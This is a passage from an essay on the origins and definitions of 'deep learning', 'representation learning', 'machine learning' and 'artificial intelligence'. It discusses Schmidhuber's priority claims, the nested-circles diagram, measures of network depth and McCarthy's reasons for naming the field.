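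where D is how often the two units are on together for real data, R is how often they are on together for reconstructions, and ε is a small step size. If D is 0.7, R is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.02. The changes stop, on average, when the reconstructions have the same regularities as the data.

The final training still uses backpropagation, with its shrinking signals, but the lower layers now begin with useful features and need only small corrections. In a second paper from 2006, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov reported an error rate of 1.2% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schmidhuber notes that this result helped draw interest to the method. Other researchers had reached lower error rates in 2003 without pretraining, 0.7% with an ordinary network and 0.4% with a convolutional one. But they had also trained their networks on distorted copies of the digits,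 which the 2006 network did not use, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Pretraining soon turned out to be unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, trained deep but otherwise standard networks by backpropagation alone. They used distorted copies of the training images and graphics processors, which made training up to 50 times faster, and reached an error rate of 0.35%. With only small shifts of the images they still got 0.95%, better than the pretrained network under fairly similar conditions. According to Schmidhuber, most of the networks that won contests up to 2014 did not use pretraining, including the winner of ImageNet in 2012. By then the name "deep learning", which had spread with pretraining, also covered networks trained by backpropagation alone, the older procedure whose problems pretraining was supposed to solve.

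The title of Hinton, Osindero and Teh's paper refers to deep *nets*, and Yoshua Bengio's long 2009 survey is called "Learning Deep Architectures for AI". In both titles, "deep" describes the thing that learns. The 2007 workshop applied the word to the learning itself and used "deep learning" as the name of a subject. Bengio's title also shows that some of these researchers thought of their work as part of AI from the start.

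"Deep learning" was not yet the settled name in 2011. The blog post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011) counted four sessions on neural networks at that year's machine learning conference, and remarked that the "once disreputable" word "neural" was replacing "deep learning" again. It suggested, not very seriously, that this was because Adam Coates and colleagues had shown that single-layer networks could work surprisingly well. The remark makes sense only if the two labels referred to much the same research and people had used "deep learning" partly to avoid an unfashionable word.

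### From "learning representations" to "representation learning"

In the same year as Dechter's paper, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning Representations by Back-propagating Errors". The paper did much to popularize backpropagation, partly by showing that useful representations emerge in the hidden layers between input and output. The method already existed. Schmidhuber traces it to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, and its application to neural networks to work by Paul Werbos in 1981.

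One of its examples used two family trees, one English and one Italian. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", and was trained to output the right relative. Each person was represented by one of 24 input units, so the input contained no information about what any two people had in common. The next layer had only six units for describing the person. After training, one of these units distinguished the English family from the Italian one, another roughly indicated the person's generation, and another indicated the branch of the family. Learning such features is now called representation learning, but the phrase became the name of a field only twenty-six years later.

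In the 1986 title, though, "learning representations" describes what a network does and doesn't name a field. Symbolic AI also used the word "representation". There, "knowledge representation" meant choosing how to write down what a program should know, which was normally a person's job. Frost and Dechter also describe their search program as transforming "the problem representation" into one that is easier to search, because each recorded conflict adds a rule to the problem. On a generous reading, their program learned representations too, although it had no features or layers.

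"Representation learning" went from naming an activity to naming a field with "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", by Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent, which circulated in 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2013. The first International Conference on Learning Representations, whose name keeps the 1986 word order "learning representations", was also held in 2013. The broader term had a practical advantage over "deep learning" because it could also cover the single-layer networks that Coates and colleagues had found to work well.

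The 2013 review matters because it used "representation learning" to define a field of study. Finding the first person to write the phrase would probably not explain much, because the two words had appeared close together in titles since the 1980s and anyone could have reversed them without noticing.

### Methods older than their name

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the usual story begins much too late. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, dates the first deep learning to 1965 and the many-layered networks of Ivakhnenko and Lapa, who worked in Soviet Ukraine. Their method, later called the group method of data handling, also builds a network from the bottom up. In its best-known form, each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and computes

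y = a + bu + cv + duv + eu² + fv²

The program fits the six constants by regression, so that y comes as close as possible to the desired output. Ten inputs give 45 pairs, each with its own candidate unit. The program tests these units on examples it kept aside, discards the poor ones, and uses the outputs of the rest as inputs for the next layer. It stops adding layers when the results on those examples no longer improve. Each layer can double the highest power in the formula, so the eight-layer network that Ivakhnenko described in 1971 could in principle represent powers up to the 256th.

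Ivakhnenko's network learned several successive levels of representation, by any reasonable description. Schmidhuber writes that Ivakhnenko "did not call them deep learning NNs, but that's what they were". The method differs from that of 2006 because every layer is trained directly to produce the desired output, whereas the 2006 method starts with pretraining without labels.

A closer precedent for the 2006 work is a system Schmidhuber himself built in 1991. It was a stack of recurrent networks, which process sequences, and he pretrained them one level at a time without labels. Each network learned to predict its next input and passed only the inputs it failed to predict to the level above. When Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun reviewed deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, they presented their work on pretraining without connecting it to this system. In his reply, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning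 Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber objects that the earlier system was very similar "in spirit and justification". His complaint looks fair with regard to the idea, but the two systems handled different kinds of data, and the 2006 papers influenced later work much more.

Schmidhuber concedes that promoting this history may "imply a conflict of interest", since it gives a prominent place to the work of Schmidhuber's own team. Readers can check the publication dates for themselves, but the habit of applying modern names to old work is open to dispute. In the same history, Schmidhuber calls the method of least squares, published by Adrien-Marie Legendre in 1805, the first neural network, because its mathematics is identical to that of a network with one layer of weights. The mathematics is identical, but that isn't evidence of what Legendre thought he was doing. The argument shows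 that the methods are old but does not establish where the terms came from.

### Which use was the coinage

Schmidhuber has given two accounts of the origin of the term "deep learning". In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he wrote that the expression was coined "relatively late, around 2006", in the context of unsupervised pretraining. His 2014 survey gives the same date. His reply to *Nature* and his 2022 history instead credit Dechter with introducing the term to machine learning and Aizenberg and colleagues with introducing it to neural networks.

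Both answers can be right because they answer different questions. Dechter's is the earliest known use in computing, but it is hard to find evidence that the modern term came from it. The meaning is different, and the 2015 review cites neither Dechter nor Aizenberg and colleagues. A missing citation is weak evidence by itself, since writers also leave out work they know. Schmidhuber's 88-page survey is stronger evidence, because he was looking for overlooked predecessors and still didn't connect the term to either of them.

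The researchers who gave "deep learning" its present meaning didn't need to take the phrase from an earlier source. Jiří Šíma had written about "loading deep networks" in 1994, and in 2005 Faustino Gomez and Schmidhuber published a paper with "learn deep" in its title. Once "deep" was an ordinary adjective for a network, several people could have arrived at "deep learning" independently. If "coinage" means the start of the current use, the credit belongs to the researchers who worked on pretraining in 2006 and 2007, as a group. The 2007 workshop is the best single marker of that start because it used the phrase as the name of the subject, though its organizers were probably already using the phrase by then.

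## Textbook definitions and whether the nested diagram holds

The nested diagram mostly holds for methods, but less well for whole systems, which often combine methods from several circles. Its inner borders depend on what counts as a learned feature or a layer, and textbooks differ on this. The border between machine learning and AI is the least clear, because no definition of AI is precise enough to settle whether fitting a straight line to data counts as AI.

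### What counts as learning

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, gave an influential definition of learning in his 1983 essay "Why Should Machines Learn?". By his definition, a system learns when it changes in a way that lets it do the same task, or another of the same kind, more efficiently and effectively the next time. Simon meant the question in the title seriously. People learn slowly and cannot copy their knowledge into someone else's head, but anyone can copy a program, so programming a machine often seemed simpler than having it learn.

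Ryszard Michalski, an editor of the book that contained Simon's essay, proposed a rival definition in 1986: "Learning is constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced." A visitor might wander around a strange town without an errand and come back knowing where the station is. By Michalski's definition, the visitor has already learned something, but by Simon's, that depends on whether they do some later task better. A newly sharpened saw does the same job better than before, so it has learned on a loose reading of Simon's definition, but not by Michalski's, because it has no representation of anything.

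Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* keeps Simon's emphasis on performance but gives a definition that is easier to check. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) quote it in full in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. Anyone applying the definition has to choose E, T and P first.

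Samuel's checkers program easily meets this definition. The task T is playing checkers, the experience E is the games the program played against itself, and the performance measure P can be the share of games it wins against a fixed opponent. Beta could not be that opponent because it kept receiving Alpha's improvements.

A cache is harder to classify. Suppose a web server takes 200 milliseconds to build a page and 2 milliseconds to fetch a stored copy. It starts with no stored copies, so the average response takes 200 milliseconds. Once four in five requests are for stored pages, the average falls to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 200 = 41.6 milliseconds. The server has learned from its past requests if P is the response time, but not if P is the share of correct pages, because the pages are the same as before. Mitchell's definition doesn't rule out speed as a measure, and Simon's phrase "more efficiently"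 seems to include it.

Few programmers would call caching machine learning. Yet Samuel's rote learning was also a cache, and it made the program play better as well as faster, because stored scores let it look further ahead for the same amount of work. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the programs use the saved time differently. Mitchell's definition therefore makes the machine-learning circle very wide. Michalski's is stricter about saws and perhaps about caches, but it creates a problem for the next circle in, because if all learning builds representations, machine learning and representation learning are the same circle.

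### The two inner circles

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, define their subject as learning representations that "make it easier to extract useful information" when somebody builds a classifier or another predictor. Deep learning methods, in their account, are the ones that combine several non-linear transformations in order to reach more abstract and more useful representations. (A linear transformation only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results. A non-linear one does something more, such as passing the sum through a curve.)

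Both definitions depend on usefulness, which is hard to judge from the representation alone. *Deep Learning for AI*, an early draft of the first chapter of Goodfellow and colleagues' textbook, gives the example of eight-digit binary, in which 3 is 00000011 and 4 is 00000100. These neighbouring numbers differ in three digits, while 1 and 129, which are far apart, differ in only one. The code stores numbers compactly but is a poor choice for a learning method that relies on similar inputs having similar answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that a classifier has an obvious goal, to make as few mistakes as possible, while the goal set for a representation is far removed from the final task.

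LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) put less weight on usefulness and more on who designs the features. They describe representation learning as a set of methods that let a machine take in raw data and automatically discover the representations needed to detect or classify things. They define deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". Each level comes from a simple non-linear module that turns the level below into something slightly more abstract. They write that the most important point is that a general-purpose procedure learns the layers of features from data, instead of human engineers designing them.

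These definitions make deep learning one kind of representation learning, so no experiment could show that it falls outside. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, had already called deep learning algorithms "special cases of representation learning". The only open question is whether people use the words this way, and many instead define deep learning by its use of neural networks. Winter and colleagues first describe it as the part of machine learning that uses neural networks, and then quote LeCun and colleagues for a "more general definition". A perceptron with one layer of weights fits only the first description, because it is a neural network but doesn't learn several levels of representation.

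The border between ordinary machine learning and representation learning looks clear in teaching. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an AI textbook, begins by noting that the previous chapter took the features as given. It then explains that people can design features from the raw data, or the system can learn them.

Other writers draw a much less clear border between machine learning and representation learning. The publisher Manning, in questions and answers on the first chapter of another textbook, describes machine learning in general as "fundamentally about discovering useful representations". In this account, deep learning differs only in automating the discovery through stacked transformations. This is close to Michalski's view, and it leaves almost nothing in the machine-learning circle outside representation learning.

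Even Bengio and colleagues say that some classic methods learn representations. A clustering program that sorts messages into ten groups represents each message by its group number. They call this a one-hot representation, because it amounts to ten switches with exactly one on, and they place decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods in the same family. They object that such representations can express very little. Ten groups distinguish ten kinds of message, whereas ten features that can each be on or off independently distinguish up to 2^10, or 1,024. On this account, the two circles differ in degree, according to how much a representation can express.

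Logistic regression is the textbook's example of machine learning without representation learning, but a hidden unit in a neural network can do the same calculation. Logistic regression's output is the model's answer, while people call the hidden unit's output a feature because another layer uses it.

### Where the drawing came from

The earliest nested drawing of the four terms found so far is in the draft chapter *Deep Learning for AI*, which seems to date from December 2014. An older one may well exist, since nested circles are an obvious way to show how the terms relate. The draft gives the same examples as the published book, except that its example for representation learning is "Autoencoders", which the book changed to "Shallow autoencoders". The correction was necessary because a stack of autoencoders, like the one in the SMS spam filter, is deep and belongs in the central circle.

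The text around the drawing explains the order of the circles: the approach in each one is meant to solve a problem left open by the approach outside it. The draft's example of a knowledge base is Cyc, whose staff typed in facts by hand. Cyc failed to understand a story about a man named Fred shaving. It had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but Fred was holding an electric razor, so it inferred that "FredWhileShaving" had electrical parts and asked whether he was still a person. With a machine that learns from data, people could avoid typing in some of these facts.

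Logistic regression can learn from data whether to recommend a caesarean delivery, but a doctor has to give it the relevant facts, such as whether the patient has a scar on the uterus. It would be useless with only a raw MRI scan, because individual pixels barely correlate with complications during delivery. Representation learning is supposed to find useful features in the scan itself. Some features, such as a speaker's accent in a recording, are nearly as hard to find as the answer, and deep learning builds them up from simpler ones.

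So the diagram was first used as part of an argument for deep learning. The same chapter openly calls machine learning "the only viable approach" to building AI systems that can work in complicated real environments. People who see the diagram in a slide deck, without the chapter's text, see only a classification.

A second chart in the chapter shows which parts of a system learn from data, ranging from none in a rule-based system to several layers of features in a deep learning system. This chart is easier to test than the circles, because one can check which parts of a system training has changed. However, it does not define how many layers make a system deep.

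### Depth depends on what counts as a step

A model's depth is the number of steps on the longest path from input to output. Goodfellow and colleagues use logistic regression to show that this number depends on what counts as a step. Logistic regression has a depth of three if multiplication, addition and applying the S-shaped curve each count as a step, but a depth of one if the whole model counts as a single step.

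If the program can add only two numbers at a time, a spam filter with 5,000 features needs 13 rounds of addition, because 13 is the smallest number of doublings that takes 1 past 5,000. Multiplication and the curve add one step each, so the filter's depth is now 15, even though it still does exactly the same thing.

Bengio and colleagues point out that changing what counts as a step changes a network's depth only by a constant factor. If every unit counts as three steps, a network eight layers deep becomes 24 deep and one with two layers becomes six deep, so the first is still four times as deep as the second. Comparisons between similar networks therefore hold under either definition. A fixed threshold such as "deep means more than five" is meaningful only if the definition of a step is also fixed.

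Some models also have a second kind of depth, based on how concepts depend on each other. Suppose a program analyzes a photograph of a face with one eye in shadow. It detects one eye, infers a face, and from the face infers that there is probably a second eye. This involves only two levels of concepts, eyes and faces, but if the program refines its estimate of each from the other n times, the calculation has 2n layers. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that a model has no single correct depth.

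Schmidhuber proposed a measure of depth that takes learning into account. It applies to a chain of events from cause to effect, such as the activity of one unit causing activity in the next. The depth is the number of links in the chain, counting from the first link whose weight can change during training. If the input feeds unit A, A feeds B, B feeds C, and C feeds the output, the chain has four links, and its depth is four if the weight of the first link can change.

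| Links that training may change | Schmidhuber's depth | Number of trainable links |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 4 |
| Only the first | 4 | 1 |
| Only the last | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If only the first link can change, the depth is still four, because the learning method has to trace an error back through the whole chain to reach the weight it can adjust. Schmidhuber mentions that one could instead count only the trainable links, which gives the same answer in many typical applications.

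By this measure, a recurrent network with only one layer of units can be deep, because it uses the same weights again at every step of a sequence. If it reads a message of 100 characters, it can have a chain of about 100 links. A problem also has a depth, which is the smallest depth at which a given network can solve it, so a network with 20 layers may be solving a shallow problem.

Schmidhuber also asked experts where shallow learning ends and deep learning begins, and got no conclusive answer. In the survey, he commits only to calling problems of depth greater than 10 "very deep". LeCun and colleagues give 5 to 20 as example depths for deep networks, but don't set 5 as a minimum. The draft chapter states that "there is no formal definition of deep learning". The published textbook says that deep learning involves more composition of learned functions or concepts than traditional machine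 learning does. That comparison works for now, but what counts as "traditional" changes over time, and a ten-layer network may look traditional to the next generation of students.

### Features without depth, and depth without features

Principal component analysis is a good test of whether representation learning is wider than deep learning. It finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. Suppose three messages contain the word "free" once, twice and three times, and have one, two and three exclamation marks respectively. Both counts average two, and all the variation lies along one diagonal. The method can therefore replace each pair of counts with a single number, −1.41, 0 or 1.41, without losing any information.

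Principal component analysis is representation learning because the system finds its own feature, and Bengio and colleagues call it probably the oldest method of extracting features. It isn't deep, and stacking layers of it doesn't make it deep. If one layer multiplies its input by 2 and the next multiplies by 3, a single layer that multiplies by 6 gives the same result. The same is true of tables of weights, which is why definitions of deep learning require non-linear steps. The method therefore fits the diagram as representation learning that is not deep learning. The diagram also makes it part of artificial intelligence, which is awkward because Karl Pearson described it in 1901, decades before that term was coined.

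Deep forests, which Zhi-Hua Zhou and Ji Feng introduced in 2017, are a test of whether deep learning needs neural networks. A decision tree sorts an example by applying a series of tests to its features, and a forest combines the predictions of many trees. In a deep forest, several forests each estimate how likely the example is to belong to each class. The program appends these estimates to the original features and passes both to the next level of forests. A spam filter with two classes and four forests per level would pass eight extra numbers to the next level. Training uses no backpropagation, and the program stops adding levels when accuracy on held-out examples stops improving, much as Ivakhnenko's program did.

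A deep forest looks like deep learning under LeCun and colleagues' definition, because its forests are non-linear modules arranged in sequence, and each level learns something that the next one uses. (One could object that the eight numbers are early guesses at the answer and not more abstract features.) It isn't deep learning under the narrower definition, which requires neural networks. The nested diagram holds under both definitions, because a deep forest is certainly machine learning. The example is evidence only against treating "deep learning" and "neural networks" as synonyms.

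A deep network with frozen random weights is a stronger counterexample to the nested diagram. The programmer sets the weights of every layer but the last at random and trains only the last layer. Such networks can work surprisingly well. In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues built a convolutional image recognizer with two stages of feature extraction, whose small detectors, or filters, had random weights. With suitable non-linear steps, it recognized almost 63% of the pictures in a standard collection of 101 kinds of object, compared with just over 65% when the filters were trained.

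Nobody designed these features, and the network did not learn them either. By Schmidhuber's measure the depth is one, the same value the survey gives for recurrent networks in which training changes only the connections to the output. LeCun and colleagues require "all (or most)" of the modules to learn, which allows a few frozen modules but excludes this network. The system is machine learning with fixed features, the same category as a spam filter that counts runs of four characters, even though the network looks deep in a diagram. Using a deep network is therefore not always deep learning, although the shared word suggests that it is.

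A much more common case falls between these two. A programmer downloads a network that somebody else trained on a large collection of photographs, freezes it, and trains a new last layer on 500 X-rays. The features are learned, but from the photographs rather than the X-rays. The two rounds of training together are deep learning, but the second alone has a depth of one because it trains only the last layer.

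### Straight lines and statistics

Fitting a straight line by least squares means choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the line is roughly y = 0.33 + 1.5x, which predicts 6.33 at x = 4. Least squares meets Mitchell's definition of learning. The task is to predict y, the experience is the points, and the performance measure is the error on new points. With four times as many points, similarly spread, the typical error in the slope halves.

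Some current writers accept this result. Scharf (2026), in *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence*, describes machine learning as a subset of AI and writes that AI can include everything now labelled machine learning, "even if that is just least squares fitting". But the same article also uses "machine learning" more loosely and, read literally, applies it to software that doesn't learn. It describes most of the software that has so far controlled spacecraft as "'traditional' forms of software and machine learning" with "non-adaptive algorithms", which often follow rigid rules.

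Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that nesting machine learning inside AI turns the curve-fitting methods scientists have used for centuries into machine learning and hence AI, often because somebody wants to benefit from the excitement about AI. Hawley had written many programs that improve an answer step by step, for example with Newton's method, and had never thought of them as learning. A small neural network that learned to add binary numbers felt quite different, although it too only adjusted numbers until they fitted. Hawley suggests that a system's purpose may matter more than its algorithm for the label "AI". Fitting a line to summarize a table of sea levels would then be statistics, but the same calculation would be AI in a self-driving car.

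If purpose determines what counts as AI, only some uses of machine learning are AI, so the machine-learning circle is not wholly inside the AI circle. Hawley nevertheless follows common usage and treats machine learning as a subset of AI.

The Dartmouth definition doesn't resolve the matter, because it depends on whether people would call the behaviour intelligent in a human. They might well call a farmer intelligent for predicting the harvest from the rainfall, but might not say the same of a clerk who worked out the same prediction from a formula. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence*, argue that there is still no generally accepted definition of intelligence and so none of AI. They sort methods by how complex a question they answer and how many measurements the data contain, rather than nesting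 the fields. Their table lists logistic regression, the textbook's standard example of machine learning, next to linear regression and hypothesis testing, apparently as statistics.

Part of the problem is that the diagram leaves out statistics. The draft chapter that contains it also describes machine learning as a branch of knowledge "at the intersection of artificial intelligence and statistics". A diagram based on that description would show AI and statistics as overlapping circles, with machine learning in the overlap. A reader would then have less reason to assume that everyone who fits a line to data is doing AI.

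### Systems that combine several methods

Hawley classes Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as symbolic AI, and writes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later chess program, mastered chess "purely by learning from self-play". The description fits AlphaZero's knowledge of good moves, but the program combines machine learning with a search procedure written by people, who also supplied the rules of chess. Its network takes a position as input and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search procedure uses these numbers to decide which lines of play to explore, and during training it ran 800 simulations before each move.

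The search adds greatly to the program's strength. For AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor that played Go, DeepMind reported a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 for the network alone. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training also depends on the search, because the network learns to imitate the search's choices.

Whether AlphaZero belongs in the central circle depends on how one reads the diagram. If a circle holds every system that uses the method it names, even in part, AlphaZero goes in the centre, and the diagram doesn't show that it also uses search. If a circle holds only systems that consist entirely of that method, AlphaZero falls outside every circle except AI. The circles nest on either reading, so AlphaZero doesn't refute the inclusion, but it does show that a system's position in the diagram is a poor description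 of how the system works. The same difficulty arose earlier with Samuel's program, which combined a hand-written search with learned weights.

A current language-model agent combines even more parts. Its core is a deep network that predicts text, which clearly belongs in the innermost circle. If somebody asks the agent to fix a bug in a spam filter, the network writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result, and the two repeat this until the job is finished. Another part of the program blocks certain commands, such as deleting files outside the project, using a list of patterns written by people, as Outlook's 58 spam patterns were.

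It is also unclear when the agent learns. Suppose its first repair of a program passes six of ten tests, then it reads the error messages, tries again and passes all ten. If the task is repairing this program and the measure is the share of tests passed, its performance has improved with experience, so it has learned by Mitchell's definition. But usually no weight in the network has changed since training ended. Schmidhuber's measure assigns a depth of zero to a chain without any changeable weight, so this learning has no depth by that measure, even though the agent contains one of the deepest networks in use.

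Such an agent can also save notes, such as that the tests fail unless a certain file exists, and read them the following week. This fits Michalski's definition very well, since the agent is constructing a representation of what it has experienced. A deep network writes the notes, but people can read and correct them much like entries in a knowledge base, which the diagram puts at the opposite end from deep networks.

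### The reply that the diagram sorts research programmes

Defenders of the diagram can answer that it was meant to show disciplines, not to sort systems. The draft chapter introduces it as a picture of "these different AI disciplines", and a discipline is a group of people with shared problems and methods. A chess program can draw on two disciplines without casting doubt on either, just as a bridge can depend on both geology and metallurgy. A frozen random network also fits this view, because deep-learning researchers study such networks partly to find out how much training contributes, and the experiment belongs to their field whatever its result.

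In their lecture *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton similarly distinguish two "quite different paradigms for AI". One, inspired by logic, treats step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and has people design the symbols and rules. The other, inspired by the brain, treats learning representations from data as the essence. These are convictions about what to work on, and an engineer can hold one while using tools from the other.

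The reply works well for AlphaZero and agents, but the caption under the drawing makes it harder to defend. The caption says each region contains "an example of an AI technology", and logistic regression and autoencoders are technologies, not disciplines. It also loses the main attraction of the circles, that their nesting appears to follow from definitions. One kind of method falls within another if every instance of the first is an instance of the second, but whether one discipline falls within another depends on what its members did. A statistician who fits lines and has never thought about intelligence is doing machine learning by Mitchell's definition, but doesn't belong to any discipline in the drawing.

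The nested diagram also doesn't match the two paradigms that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe. They present them as rivals, which one would naturally draw side by side inside AI. In the diagram, learning has three named circles, while the logic-inspired tradition occupies the space around them, with no outline or name of its own and knowledge bases as its only example.

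## What researchers say about why they chose the names

John McCarthy later said that he chose "artificial intelligence" to state an aim openly and to avoid association with cybernetics. Yann LeCun says that he and his colleagues took up "deep learning" because other researchers made fun of neural networks. Recollections like these are the best evidence of motive, since people who name something in a paper or a funding request rarely explain their choice. But people give these accounts decades later, and most come from those whose terms caught on.

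### Why McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy spent the summer of 1952 at Bell Labs, where he and Claude Shannon decided to collect papers for a book. McCarthy hoped that people would write about intelligent machines. But McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that Shannon didn't want to seem arrogant, so they avoided any title that suggested machine intelligence and called the book *Automata Studies*. In mathematics, an automaton is an abstract machine that moves from one state to another depending on its input, like a turnstile that unlocks when it receives a coin. People can prove theorems about automata without caring about intelligence, and most of the contributors did that. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024) counts only one or two papers in the book related to machine intelligence.

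McCarthy found many of the papers in *Automata Studies* "pedestrian", and when naming the Dartmouth summer study, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He used the same phrase in 2006, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*. A year later, in *Oral History of John McCarthy*, he made the choice sound more casual when he told Nilsson (2007): "I had to call it something". He also admitted that he had no right to complain about the book, because it contained a famous paper by the logician Stephen Kleene. The dates fit his account, because although the book came out only in 1956, its editors had been asking for papers since 1952. McCarthy had therefore probably read most of the papers before he wrote the proposal in August 1955.

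The better-known reason McCarthy gave for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Its central idea was feedback, as in a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. McCarthy called this escape "one of the reasons" for the term in a hostile 1988 review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener "as a guru" nor to have to argue with him.

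McCarthy did not mention cybernetics when he explained the name in 1987, in 2006 or to Nilsson. He made the 1988 remark in reply to a historian who had listed Wiener among the influences on early AI, so he had good reason to stress the distance between them. The remark may still be true, since he offered it as only one reason among several. The 1955 proposal is little help, because McCarthy and his colleagues used "artificial intelligence" in the first sentence without explaining it. None of their seven topics is feedback, which fits the 1988 account. But one is neuron nets, which also interested cyberneticians, so with the new name they avoided Wiener's vocabulary more than his subject matter.

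McCarthy's memory was good but not perfect. He wrote the 1987 account without looking at documents, and in it he thought that Oliver Selfridge had also agreed to sign the proposal, but Selfridge is not among its four signatories. He dated his arrival at Dartmouth to February 1955 in one account and to 1954 in another. He told Nilsson that he had always traced his interest in AI to a 1948 symposium on the brain and behaviour, where he supposed the speakers had discussed intelligent computer programs. When he looked up the proceedings many years later, he found no hint of such a discussion.

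He was also unsure whether he had coined the phrase. In 1987 and again in 2007, he said he had a vague feeling of having come across it before, though nobody had ever found where. Russell Kirsch's 1954 seminar notes are one possible source, if they really contain the words.

### Early resistance to the name

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom McCarthy called the stars of the Dartmouth meeting, kept using "complex information processing" for some years. According to the historian Vassilis Galanos, Newell thought that name was more exact and responsible. McCarthy thought a field's name should express its long-term goal. In 1987, directly after naming Newell and Simon, he wrote that the organizations that resisted the term "artificial intelligence" the longest "didn't contribute much to the subject".

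In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), McCarthy said that IBM purged its AI research in 1959 and officially did none until 1983. One reason, allegedly, was that machines as smart as people were bad for IBM's public image. The company wanted the computers it was selling to businesses to look familiar and unfrightening. McCarthy connected the purge with one of IBM's slogans, "data processing, not computing".

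McCarthy was a consultant to one of the IBM projects but worked at MIT by then, and he told Aspray to ask Nathaniel Rochester and Arthur Samuel what had happened. He also called the people responsible "villains", so he was hardly a neutral witness. IBM's own research journal published Samuel's checkers paper in July 1959, with "machine learning" in the title. Either the purge came later that year or the company minded talk of learning less than talk of intelligence, but one paper is not enough to tell which.

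### Perceptron research under other names

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what networks with one layer of adjustable weights cannot do. Many readers took it as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In a 2026 interview with Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*, Yann LeCun said that the people who had worked on perceptrons "kept working on the same stuff" but changed its name. He said that Bernard Widrow of Stanford renamed one branch "adaptive filters", and that the other became "statistical pattern recognition", which sounded much more serious.

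LeCun is right that the mathematics stayed the same. In 1960 Widrow and Marcian Hoff described a simple network called Adaline. Like the logistic-regression spam filter, it changes each weight by the error times the input times a small step size, but it measures the error on the weighted sum itself, without the curve. If the inputs are the black and white squares of a grid, and the desired output is 1 for one letter and −1 for another, Adaline can learn to tell the two letters apart. An adaptive filter applies the same rule to a signal, for example to remove the echo from a telephone line. Its inputs are the last few values of the outgoing sound, and the desired output is the echo that comes back. Suppose the last two values were 1.0 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.2 and 0.4. The filter predicts an echo of 0.4, but the real echo is 0.6, so the error is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weights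 become 0.22 and 0.41. The filter subtracts its prediction from the line, so the caller hears less echo as the weights improve.

The timing fits LeCun's account less well. Widrow and Hoff had already called their 1960 paper "Adaptive Switching Circuits", and Widrow wrote a Stanford report on "adaptive filters" in 1966, three years before *Perceptrons*. Selfridge had used "pattern recognition" even earlier, in the title of a talk at the 1955 session on learning machines in Los Angeles, before anyone had built a perceptron. Researchers therefore moved to names that already existed, and some had been using them from the start.

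An old name can become more attractive when its rival becomes an embarrassment. But LeCun, who was born in 1960, knows this period from reading. As a student in the early 1980s he read old papers in a library, and his "bible" was Richard Duda and Peter Hart's textbook on pattern recognition. That reading makes him a good judge of whether the methods were the same, but he has no firsthand knowledge of why anyone in 1969 preferred one name to another.

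### Avoiding "AI" and the AI effect

Geoffrey Hinton was in Britain when funding for AI dried up after a very critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Galanos (2024) asked him about the common claim that researchers then gave their work other names. Hinton remembered that there were almost no university posts in AI, that his fellow student Mark Steedman had to take a job in psychology, and that the Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge was "the kind of place you had to go" to do AI. He did not describe anyone renaming their work, but moving to a psychology department has much the same effect, because the researcher's later papers appear as the work of a psychologist.

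There is less evidence that researchers avoided the term "AI" in later decades than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. The reporter John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term when the field was at its lowest, because they feared people would take them for "wild-eyed dreamers". Markoff was summarizing what others had done. LeCun told Mitchell that when Facebook hired him in 2013, the company wanted work that not everyone called AI yet. His account is first-hand, but it shows only that people did not yet use the term by default.

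People in the field also complain that a problem stops counting as AI once somebody solves it, which is now known as the AI effect. It is usually summed up as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Douglas Hofstadter published in 1979 as a theorem of the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote in his CV that he had actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about people who think intelligence is uniquely human and so deny it to any machine that succeeds, while the popular version is about the name of a field. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, also from 1979, is closer to Tesler's version. It describes a chorus of critics who responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it wasn't thinking.

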